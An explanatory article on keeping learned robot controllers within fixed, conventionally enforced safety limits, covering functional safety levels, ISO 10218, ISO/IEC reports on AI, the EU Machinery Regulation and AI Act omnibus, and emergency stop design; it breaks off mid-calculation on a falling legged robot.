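# Fixed safety limits around learned controllers in machinery and robots

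## Safety functions, safety envelopes and learned controllers

Industrial machines run under two layers of control. One directs the work, such as moving an arm to a part or a truck to a loading bay. The other protects people by stopping the machine, slowing it or confining it to an area, regardless of what the first layer commands. For decades engineers wrote both layers by hand. In some robots a neural network now directs the work, and nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave in situations its training did not cover. One response is to keep the protective layer conventional and fixed in advance, and to let the network operate within its limits. This approach relies on an older engineering discipline called functional safety.

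For example, a robot arm might pick loose castings out of a bin and set them on a conveyor. A neural network, trained on recorded picks and trial grasps, receives the joint angles and an image from a camera pointed into the bin, and outputs a target speed for each joint many times a second. Roboticists call such a network a policy. The policy determines which casting the arm goes for, from which side, and how the arm responds when the grasp slips. Circuits and software separate from the policy limit the arm's speed and reach, and control whether it keeps moving when a worker steps into its working area. They measure the positions and speeds of the joints, compare them with stored limits and cut the power to the motors when a value exceeds its limit. The comparison is the same whether the excessive command came from a blurred image, a software bug or a casting of an unfamiliar shape. Some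 designs add a gate, a component that checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors.

A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. Examples include stopping when a guard opens and keeping a robot arm below a set speed while someone stands beside it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) instead defines the term by purpose, as a function meant "to achieve or maintain a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) adopts this definition. A safe state is a condition that the machine can reach and hold in which it poses no unacceptable risk; for the arm, this usually means standing still with the brakes on. Because the definition refers to a specific event, an engineer has to identify a possible accident before designing a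 function to prevent it, and an accident that nobody identified may have no such function.

The safety envelope is the set of positions, speeds, forces and commands that a machine's safety functions permit. Engineers fix it before use, and the controller inside it cannot alter it. A learned controller is one whose mapping from inputs to actions came from training on data or on trial, where an engineer would otherwise have written it out. If q stands for the joint positions of the arm, v for the speed of its tool and F for the force it exerts on contact, a simple envelope is

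E = { (q, v, F) : q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max, v ≤ v_max, F ≤ F_max }

The policy a = π_θ(o) maps an observation o to an action a using its trained weights θ. E does not depend on θ, so retraining the policy changes which points of E the arm visits and how often it reaches the edge, but does not change E itself. A limit may still vary during operation. For example, v_max may fall as a person approaches, but the rule that links distance to speed must stay fixed.

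A penalty used in training gives a much weaker assurance than a fixed limit. When engineers train a policy by trial and error, they can lower its score each time the simulated arm hits someone or moves too fast, and the resulting policy does either less often. The reduction depends on the situations that came up in training and on the weight the engineers gave the penalty. Once training ends, the penalty does not check the real arm's speed against a limit. An alarm does, but the operator must stop the arm, which keeps moving if the operator is looking elsewhere.

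A physical fence keeps people away from the arm but does not control the arm. It needs no sensor or software, so it keeps working when both fail. When somebody opens the door in the fence, however, a switch has to stop the arm, and that is a safety function. Many installations now have no fence and rely on laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own limits, so safety depends much more on the reliability of those functions.

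### How engineers grade a safety function

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. Engineers begin with a risk assessment, in which they list the ways the machine could hurt someone and estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm. They then reduce the risk until it is tolerable, following an order of priority that ISO/IEC take from the IEC 61508 series. Inherently safe design comes first, such as a lighter arm with rounded edges. Guards and protective devices come second, and safety functions belong in this group. Information for users, such as a warning light, comes last.

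The assessment also determines how reliable each safety function has to be. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard most machine builders use for this, the designer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. These judgments determine a Performance Level (PL) from a to e. If the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, the result is PL d when people have a fair chance of avoiding the harm and PL e when they have hardly any.

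Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure that leaves the function unable to act when needed. The IEC standards use Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) for the same ranges.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| PL d | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| PL e | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

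A rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour is one in about 114 years of continuous running, and 10⁻⁷ is one in about 1,140 years. Such a failure can injure someone only if the arm also exceeds its limit, with a person in reach, before anyone notices that the protection has failed.

A single relay or processor cannot easily reach these figures, so designers use two channels. Each channel measures the speed of the arm, can cut the power, and checks the other, and a disagreement between them stops the machine. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a self-test finds any failed channel within T = 24 hours. Both channels then fail independently within one test interval at a rate of roughly λ²T, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is far better than PL e requires. But if only 2% of the failures come from an event that hits both channels together, such as overheating or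 a voltage surge, that share adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and lowers the function to PL d. Such common-cause failures, in which one event disables or misleads two components that were meant to be independent, often limit how safe a duplicated system can be.

Duplication helps against random hardware faults, such as a worn relay in one channel, but not against a mistake that both channels share. If a programmer enters the speed limit in the wrong unit and both processors run the same program, their outputs will match despite the error. Such a failure is systematic, meaning that it follows deterministically from its cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation removes it. According to ISO/IEC, functional safety dealt mainly with random failures when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and its focus moved to systematic failures as software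 took over. The remedy is a controlled development process, in which engineers specify what the function must do, build to that specification, have others review the work, test each requirement and control every later change.

A neural network fits this scheme badly. Its mistakes are systematic, since the same image through the same weights normally gives the same wrong output, and two copies of the network will make the same mistakes. The usual remedy for systematic faults starts from a written specification, but a learned function gets its behaviour largely from data. If the network keeps learning in service, its behaviour also drifts from what the engineers tested. A fixed envelope avoids these problems for the hazards it covers. The policy, unlike the speed monitor, needs no PL because the safety argument does not depend on the policy behaving well.

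A high PL means only that the function will rarely fail to enforce its limit. Whether the limit is right depends on the risk assessment, and a monitor at PL e will reliably enforce a speed limit even if it was badly chosen.

IEC 61508 is the generic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and companies that make safety controllers or sensors typically design to it. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 are specific to machinery. ISO 13849-1 uses PLs and also covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts, such as the valve that vents a press. IEC 62061 uses SILs. A machine builder can generally choose between these two, and will often assemble a safety function from components whose makers followed IEC 61508.

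### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

These standards grade a safety function after someone has decided that the machine needs it. For industrial robots, ISO 10218 largely determines which safety functions are needed. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot as delivered by its manufacturer, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

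The most important change for this section is that the standard now states its safety functions explicitly. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) reports that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few and the new edition requires more than 20. Roberta Nelson Shea led the working group behind the revision and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, so she knows the text well but is hardly a neutral judge of it. She says much of the new wording states what careful readers had already inferred from the old. For example, the earlier edition never stated a safety factor for lifting capacity, but she is not aware that this ever caused a problem, since a robot that could not carry its load would not have worked. Actual machines have therefore changed less than the increase in required functions suggests. Still, she says every manufacturer has gaps to close before the old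 edition lapses, probably in spring 2027.

The clauses of ISO Part 1 cover each side of an envelope as defined above. Mechanical stops, electro-mechanical limits, software limits and dynamic limits restrict position. Speed has its own monitoring function. Power and force limiting covers force and is meant for robots that people may touch. Other clauses concern commands: only one control station may be in charge at a time, and the robot may not restart until someone has reset it. Since no arm stops instantly, there are also functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. Machine learning does not appear in any of the clause headings. A speed limit applies however the motion is produced, which is why a standard for programmed robots can also serve for trained ones.

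The revision also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share their space with people. Most of its requirements went into Part 2, and Part 1 no longer uses the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation". The committee's reason is that only a whole application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that presses gently enough to be harmless with a rubber gripper can still injure someone when it holds a blade, so the arm and its policy alone cannot establish that an application is safe. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become its own standard eventually.

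Cybersecurity requirements are also new, but they apply only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. They matter for safety envelopes because software limits are stored values, and anyone who can access them can change the limits. Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and specifies a maximum-force test for Class I robots.

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, and it does not cover the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a driverless truck or another moving platform. A legged robot with two arms might therefore fall under the standard for what its arms do but need other rules for walking and falling.

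### Where the standards place machine learning

ISO addressed machine learning in machinery before it revised the robot standard. Its short technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) explains how to apply ordinary risk assessment to machines that learn. The report covers only machine learning designed to act within specific limits. It excludes systems that may go beyond their limits and safety systems that use AI. The full text is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery — Relationship with ISO 12100 — Part 5* (2024).

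One of its examples is a laser cutter for sheet metal that lifts out the finished parts with more than 2,500 suction cups and pushes them free with 180 pins. When a part jams, the machine tries again in a different way. Data from the successful retries go to a central process that passes the improved method to other machines of the same type, so the behaviour of the whole fleet changes over time. The safety assessment stays the same because guards keep people away from the cutting table. The report finds no new hazard and calls for no further measures.

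A driverless truck in a factory is harder to make safe. Without AI, it follows set routes, mostly apart from people, but with AI it chooses its own route and speed and crosses areas where people work. According to the report, this adds to the risk of collision through higher speeds, harder acceleration, sudden turns and travel through places without enough clearance. Guards no longer help, so the truck relies on sensors that detect bystanders and slow, stop or redirect it, with a detection field that adjusts to its speed and position. A cap on speed ensures that contact does no harm. The AI can therefore choose the route only within a predetermined boundary, and the speed only up to a predetermined limit.

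The report concludes that ordinary risk assessment can completely address the risks that AI brings to machinery. This claim is modest because the text in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition ties it to limits that the manufacturer has specified, and the report's scope excludes machines without such limits. The examples show that the method does not require knowing what the learned part will do, provided that something else enforces the limits. The EU Machinery Regulation makes limits of this kind a legal requirement.

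The 2024 report on functional safety and AI, usually cited as TR 5469, ranges more widely. In it ISO/IEC distinguish three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, as when a neural network recognises a person in a camera image and its output triggers the stop.
- A safety function without AI that keeps AI-controlled equipment safe.
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions.

The bin-picking arm belongs under the middle entry, as does every learned controller that works inside a fixed envelope. The classification is by function, so one machine can fall under two entries. If the arm's builder replaced the laser scanner that detects workers with a trained vision system, the policy would still work inside an envelope, but AI would be part of the function that enforces it. That design would be far harder to defend, because mature functional safety standards do not cover AI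 and some expressly forbid it.

TR 5469 deals mostly with this harder case and with AI as a development tool. It covers conventional protection around an AI controller in a clause on supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, and in two of its "usage levels", a scale from A to D for how closely AI is involved in a safety function. Level D applies when the AI has no effect on the safety function because of sufficient separation and control of its behaviour. Level C applies when the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. TR 5469's example is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act.

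That example applies to the arm, and the effect can be large. The machinery standards estimate the dangerous failure rate of a switching part as 0.1 × C / B10D, where C is the number of operations per hour and B10D is the number of operations after which a tenth of such parts have failed dangerously. Suppose a contactor with a B10D of one million cuts the motor power at every protective stop (a stop that a safety function starts automatically). If the arm runs into a limit once an hour, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a newly trained policy picks faster but runs into a limit once a minute, the rate rises to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is worse than PL d allows for a whole function, and the contactor reaches one million operations in under two years of continuous running. Retraining a policy can therefore require the manufacturer to recheck the calculation behind a PL d claim, even when the envelope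 and the circuit that enforces it have not changed.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German accident insurers' research institute objected that the draft report's usage levels take no account of how dangerous the machine as a whole is. A policy on a small bench-top arm and one on a forging press could both rate as C. They also questioned why the scheme's other axis sorts AI technologies by whether existing functional safety standards can cover them, when the report was written because those standards did not address AI. The published version kept both axes, so both objections still apply.

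TR 5469 is a technical report and is not binding. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification that will contain requirements. The project entry for the first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, keeps the same three uses and includes requirements on architectures, processes and methods. The proposal for the guidance part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes the protective function around an AI system as "based on conventional technology". The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, had reached the committee draft stage, which is still some way from publication, and comments closed on 11 April 2026. For now, a manufacturer who puts a trained policy inside a conventional envelope grades the safety functions under ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, as for any other machine, and has only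 informative reports to consult on how the policy may affect them.

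## Limits that a machine may not change for itself

The standards and technical reports described so far are voluntary, but in the European Union the fixed envelope also has a basis in law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Legislators have amended it twice, most recently in July 2026, without changing that date.

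Nobody may sell a machine or put one into service in the EU unless it meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation. The manufacturer assesses the risks, documents how the design meets each applicable requirement, and affixes the CE mark. A company that builds a robot for its own factory also counts as a manufacturer. The Regulation covers the whole of a legged robot with two arms, whereas ISO 10218 might cover only what its arms do. Road vehicles, military and police machines, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt. A university's experimental walking robot can therefore remain exempt until someone sells the design or puts the robot to work.

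### What section 1.2.1 requires

Point (d) of section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which covers control systems, is the closest that EU law comes to a fixed safety envelope. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may modify the settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the machine's learning phase. A later point in the same section requires the design to prevent such modifications, so a warning in the manual would probably not be enough.

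Suppose the risk assessment for the bin-picking arm sets v_max at 0.25 metres per second while a worker is within reach. The policy may learn to move at 0.1 metres per second, or along a different path, but nothing it learns may raise the limit to 0.3. The technician who services the arm may not raise it either, because Annex III's definition of operators includes people who install, adjust, maintain and repair a machine as well as those who run it.

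The prohibition covers only changes that could create a hazard, so a machine could lawfully lower its speed limit as its brakes wear. Lowering a limit can also be dangerous, since an arm that cuts its grip force while holding a heavy casting may drop it. A manufacturer who wants the machine to adjust its limits would have to show that every adjustment it can make is safe, and locking the limits will usually be simpler.

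An owner who wants a faster arm can still have it altered, but whoever alters it may take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens when the alteration is a "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable and strong. Retraining the policy inside an unchanged envelope would not normally meet this test, but retraining that forces the owner to add a scanner and reprogram the stop function probably would.

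Three further duties apply to machines that are built to work with some degree of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is wholly or partly "self-evolving":

- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
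- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The recording duty applies to the safety system, so the record for the arm would show that the speed monitor cut the power at a given moment. On a literal reading, it need not include the camera image or the command from the policy that led to the stop. Authorities may request the data only to check conformity. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the same data would matter in a dispute over liability for an accident but could be difficult to obtain for that purpose. All machinery also needs a separate log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. This log runs for five years from each upload and complements the rules that protect safety software against corruption.

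Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, interprets the duty to keep the machine correctable as requiring mechanisms that interrupt or correct harmful actions. Section 1.2.1 does not specify who must be able to correct the machine or how quickly. Other sections of Annex III set requirements for emergency stops and for the remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. This is hard when nobody can predict a policy's future behaviour, but a fixed envelope makes it much easier by limiting that behaviour however the policy changes. A general principle of Annex III relaxes all these duties where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective in full, but the machine must still approach the objective as far as possible.

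### Frozen weights and the word "self-evolving"

The European Parliament and Council did not define "self-evolving". This matters because most trained networks do not learn in service. The manufacturer trains the network, freezes its weights and ships the same file to every customer.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers such networks as well. It holds that a system qualifies if it can respond to patterns that nobody programmed, regardless of when it acquired that capability. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) would then remain "self-evolving" after its weights were frozen. Intertek refers to research and expert interpretations without naming any, and the broad reading would raise demand for the AI assurance services it sells. But Recital 54 of the Regulation gives its argument some support. The recital justifies the stricter treatment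 by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network is as opaque as one that is still learning.

Mahler uses "self-evolving" and "self-learning" interchangeably. His example is a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles by drawing on its past encounters with them, which a frozen network cannot do. The Regulation's wording favours this narrower reading. It refers to hazards that an "intended evolution" poses over the machine's lifecycle, which suggests a change after sale. Annex I also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If all machine learning were self-evolving, the legislators could have left out "self-evolving behaviour".

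Some products fall between the two readings. A manufacturer might freeze the weights in each arm but collect data from the whole fleet, retrain the policy centrally and send out a new version every month. No arm changes its own behaviour, but each behaves differently from when its buyer first assessed it. ISO's report on machine learning describes a similar case, in which laser cutters share improved methods for removing jammed parts.

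The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that may settle the matter, though it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a company that sells CE-marking software, reports that an expert group approved the first chapters on 5 November 2026. For section 1.2.1, these chapters explain only the points on outside influences and the five-year log. The editorial group had not yet agreed on its draft about AI safety functions.

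This dispute matters much less for a policy inside a conventional envelope than for a network that itself performs a safety function. Point (d), which fixes the limits, applies to every control system whether or not its behaviour evolves. Under the narrow reading, a frozen policy would be exempt from the duties on task and movement space, recording and correction. A cautious manufacturer can meet most of these duties anyway, since the envelope already bounds the movement space and its monitors can log the stops they trigger.

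### The task of a general-purpose robot

A movement space is a set of positions, so a monitor can check that a machine stays within it by comparing measurements with stored limits. A task is harder to express as stored limits, because the Regulation does not define "task" and a robot that takes spoken instructions may get a new one every few minutes.

Mahler points out that the user often determines what a robot does and where, while the duty falls on the manufacturer. The tasks and the space change with the user's wishes, and a software update or a new hand may let the robot do more. He concludes that the parameters have to be adaptable and leaves the details to future standards.

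A stricter reading starts from the manufacturer's risk assessment, which must determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use. On this reading, the task is what the manufacturer assessed and described in the instructions, and a user can choose only within those limits. Recital 12 fits this reading, since it describes machinery that works on defined tasks but can learn new actions within them. The arm could then learn new ways of grasping a casting, but it could not be used to hand tools to a colleague.

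Neither reading determines how wide the task may be. If the manufacturer of a household robot defines its task as "moving objects of up to five kilograms", almost everything the robot could do with its arms is part of the task, and the duty adds little to the limits on position and force. If the task is "loading the dishwasher", some component has to detect when the robot is doing something else. Putting a knife in the rack and holding it out to a child can involve the same positions, speeds and forces, so the envelope E defined earlier cannot distinguish them. A component that could would probably also be a trained model, so the manufacturer would be relying on machine learning to enforce the limit.

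By definition, a machine is an assembly joined together "for a specific application", and an assembly that cannot perform one by itself is only "partly completed machinery". A bare robot arm usually belongs in the second category. The company that adds the gripper, the software and the work cell makes the finished machine and has to define its task. This arrangement suits factories, where an integrator knows the application, but it works much less well for a humanoid robot sold as ready for any household job, because the robot goes from maker to user without an integrator.

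### When the learned part performs the safety function

Annex I lists categories of machinery for which the manufacturer's own assessment may not be enough. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems embedded in it. The assessment of Part A products must always involve a notified body, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission on the Regulation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

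The bin-picking policy is not in Part A because it performs no safety function. If the arm's builder replaced the laser scanner with a vision system that kept learning to recognise workers, the vision system would be in Part A. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), limits the assessment to the embedded system, so the notified body would examine the vision system and the manufacturer would assess the policy and the rest of the arm. This division could miss problems in how the policy and the vision system interact, for example if the policy often moves the arm into positions where it blocks the camera's view.

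The frozen-weights dispute has its largest practical effect here. On the broad reading, a frozen person detector always goes to a notified body, while on the narrow reading this depends on how the manufacturer sells it. A detector sold separately falls under Part B, which covers protective devices that detect people. Its maker can self-declare conformity only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Using these standards creates a legal presumption that a product complies. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that none yet addresses AI under the Regulation, so for now a separately sold detector would go to a notified body on either reading. If the manufacturer builds the detector into its own arm, the narrow reading may leave the assessment to the manufacturer alone.

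Learned safety functions need not stay in Part A permanently. A category belongs there when it presents a serious inherent risk and meets one of several other conditions, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing its risk. The Commission could move learned safety functions to Part B once standards for them exist and the assessment methods mature.

### The 2026 omnibus

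Learned safety functions would also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its high-risk rules cover AI used as a safety component of a product that requires third-party assessment. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to another list in the Act from 27 July 2026. For products on that list, the AI Act still determines which AI counts as high-risk, but nearly all the resulting duties must come from the law on the product itself.

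The Commission therefore has to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, which leaves more than 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without them. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act.

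Industry defends the change by arguing that two laws would have required much of the same work twice. Mahler described the overlap before the omnibus. Both laws require records and a way for people to intervene, but the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires event logs to be kept for at least six months. A manufacturer would have had to build and document systems to meet both sets of requirements. In recital 42 of the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also cite possible overlaps and the need for simpler rules.

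Trade unions can object that workers lose some protections in the transfer. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and several duties of providers, but they need not reflect the duties of those who use the systems. One of these duties would have required employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing high-risk AI at the workplace. The new requirements concern health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The loss is real but limited, because employers must still consult workers about new technology under EU workplace law, and AI that a company uses to monitor or evaluate its staff stays directly under the AI Act, even if it runs on a robot.

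The procedure is also open to objection. The title of the Commission's proposal, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), names only the AI Act and aviation law. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Legislators replaced known duties with a mandate to write new ones, and EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

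The bin-picking arm is largely unaffected. The omnibus narrows "safety function" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risk, and a recital excludes AI meant solely for automation or better performance. An AI system can still count as a safety component if its malfunction endangers people. The envelope makes such danger less likely because it keeps a malfunctioning policy within safe limits. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) report that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, two months before the omnibus became law. The guidelines create no new obligations.

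### Voluntary standards in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to section 1.2.1. The main American robot standard, R15.06, is a national adoption of ISO 10218. It is a consensus standard written by a committee of manufacturers, users and other specialists, and federal law does not require robot makers to follow it. Harmonised standards in the EU are also voluntary, but a manufacturer who does not follow them must meet the essential requirements another way.

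The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, has no regulation specific to robots, but it applies general rules on guarding machines and isolating them from power during maintenance. For other hazards it can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To defend a citation under this clause, OSHA must show that the employer or the industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A consensus standard can serve as evidence of both.

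These duties fall on the employer who uses the robot, while the Machinery Regulation puts them on the manufacturer before sale. If a learned controller in an American factory could raise its own speed limit, OSHA could cite the employer for exposing workers to the hazard. The robot's maker would mainly have to answer for it through product liability claims after an injury and through contracts with customers who require R15.06.

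## Emergency stops and the search for a safe state

When a machine passes one of its limits, or somebody comes too close to it, the protective layer usually stops it, because standing still is normally a safe state. The machine has to be able to reach that state from whatever it was doing and stay there for as long as necessary, perhaps until a technician arrives the next morning. The bin-picking arm, bolted to the floor with its brakes on, can do both. A walking robot may fall before it reaches a standstill, and an arm that holds a casting with a battery-powered magnet is safe only until the battery runs out.

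Engineers distinguish stops by what starts them and why. An operator uses a normal stop to end work. Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation requires every machine to have a control for this, which must take priority over the start controls. Power to the motors must be cut once the machine has stopped. If the power has to stay on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain its standstill. A protective stop starts automatically, for example when a worker crosses a light curtain. An emergency stop starts with one human action, overrides every other command and lasts until someone resets it by hand.

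Protective stops and emergency stops also differ in how work resumes. After a protective stop, the arm may restart by itself once the worker has left, if this creates no hazard. After an emergency stop, a person must restart it, because the machine cannot determine why somebody pressed the button.

### From button press to standstill

IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, sorts stops into categories by what happens to the power. The drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors, carry out each category through a matching safety function.

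| Stop category | Power to the motors | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | Stays on while the machine slows, then goes off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | Stays on while the machine slows and afterwards | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

Safe torque off blocks the current that makes the motor turn. It does not brake the motor, so a spinning saw blade coasts and a raised arm sinks unless a mechanical brake holds it. Safe stop 1 slows the motor under power and then applies safe torque off. Safe stop 2 also slows the motor, but then holds it in position under power while a monitor checks that it does not move. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, since category 2 keeps power on the motors.

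Suppose the arm is carrying a casting at 1 metre per second when a worker hits the emergency stop button. The button opens two contacts, one for each channel of the safety controller, which responds within 20 milliseconds and commands a safe stop 1. The drives now ignore the policy's target speeds and slow the arm at 4 metres per second squared. With speed v, response time t and deceleration a, the tool travels

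s = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.02 m + 0.125 m = 14.5 cm

The arm comes to rest 0.27 seconds after the button press. The brakes need another 0.1 seconds to close, and then the drives remove the torque. A category 1 stop also has a category 0 stop as a backup. If a faulty drive fails to slow the arm, a timer in the safety controller expires after, say, half a second and triggers safe torque off and the brakes.

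With a category 0 stop, the torque would disappear after 20 milliseconds, the arm would move freely for the 0.1 seconds the brakes take to engage, and the brakes would then stop it abruptly. This would put more strain on the gearboxes and on the gripper's hold on the casting. A machine with heavy rotating parts and no brakes can take much longer to stop if its power is cut at once than if its own motors slow it down.

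### What the button must do

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stop functions, and section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III set largely the same requirements. The function must be available at all times and in every operating mode. This matters most during maintenance and programming, when a technician may stand beside a robot arm with the guards open. Selecting a mode disables all the others but leaves the emergency stop working. When using one control station locks out the others, the emergency stop buttons on all of them still work.

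The button must also latch, so that the stop command persists until someone deliberately releases the button. Releasing it must only permit a restart, with a separate command needed to start the machine. Suppose a worker presses the button because a colleague is inside the cell. If releasing the button started the arm, someone could do that without checking who was inside. The separate start command gives people another chance to check. The button must also be unable to latch without sending the stop command, because people may assume that the machine has stopped when they see the button pressed in.

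The stop must be as quick as possible without creating new risks, so a designer may choose category 1 over category 0. Where necessary, the button must also trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. For example, a mill that squeezes rubber between two rollers may reverse them to release a trapped hand. If the arm feeds a conveyor that could be dangerous to leave running, the button must stop the conveyor too.

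Under both texts, the emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards and cannot replace them, because people take time to react. If a worker takes one second to notice a problem and another to reach the button, the arm travels 2 metres before the safety controller receives a signal and 14.5 centimetres afterwards. ISO 13850 therefore sets a minimum of only PL c, one grade below PL d, although the risk assessment may require a higher level.

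The Regulation exempts hand-held machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. The second exemption applies only if the stop would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures that the risk requires. The maker of a walking robot would have a weak case for this exemption on the grounds that a stop makes the robot fall, because a button that makes the robot kneel would allow such a measure.

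### Why the stop must bypass the policy

A policy trained to halt when it receives a stop command as an input would probably do so in most cases, but its response would depend on its weights and on everything else in the observation at that moment. To rely on it, engineers would have to show that the policy halts for every possible camera image, and no test programme can cover them all. The computer that runs the policy may also freeze while the drives keep following its last command. People often press the stop button because the policy is already acting wrongly, so the stop would depend on the faulty component.

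In most cases, Annex III rules out sending the emergency stop signal through the learned policy. A fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received the stop command. The signal therefore runs from the button to the safety controller and then to the drives and brakes.

The policy still needs a signal that the arm has stopped. Without it, the policy goes on calculating target speeds while nothing moves, and a policy with a memory of recent observations may command a sudden large movement after the restart. Designers can also clear the policy's memory and limit its first commands after a restart. The safety controller does not need any signal from the policy in return.

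### Trapped people and suspended loads

Even for a robot arm on a fixed base, standing still can be unsafe. If the arm pins a worker's forearm against the rim of the bin, an emergency stop ends the motion, but the brakes then hold the robot arm in place with the forearm still trapped. After a category 2 stop, the motors would also resist anyone trying to push the robot arm away.

A brake release lets colleagues free a trapped worker by moving the arm by hand, although an arm without a counterweight may sink when its brakes open. The manufacturer's instructions must describe how to free people quickly and gently. Alternatively, the arm can back off a few centimetres along the path it came by. That path was clear a moment ago, but the worker may since have reached into it with the other hand. A low force limit set in advance avoids much of this problem by keeping the clamping force tolerable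 until help arrives.

Cutting too much power is dangerous when a machine is holding a suspended load. If an electromagnet holds a 20 kg casting 1.5 metres above the floor and the stop circuit switches off the magnet, the casting lands with about 290 joules of energy. Annex III requires that no piece held by a machine fall after a stop or a power failure. It also allows circuits that hold parts to stay connected when a technician isolates the rest of the machine, provided that special steps protect the people working there. A gripper held closed by a spring is simpler because it holds the casting without power. A magnet with a battery holds it for a limited time, so somebody has to lower the casting or clear the area before the battery runs out.

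These hazards can also occur together. If the gripper has closed on a worker's fingers along with the casting, opening it frees the fingers but drops the casting. The safety controller may also have no sensor that can detect the fingers.

### Why a legged robot cannot simply switch off

For a legged robot, standing upright takes continuous work by the motors. When the power goes off, the knees give way. If brakes lock the joints instead, the stiff body topples as soon as its centre of mass is no longer above its feet. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres releases

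E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 700 J

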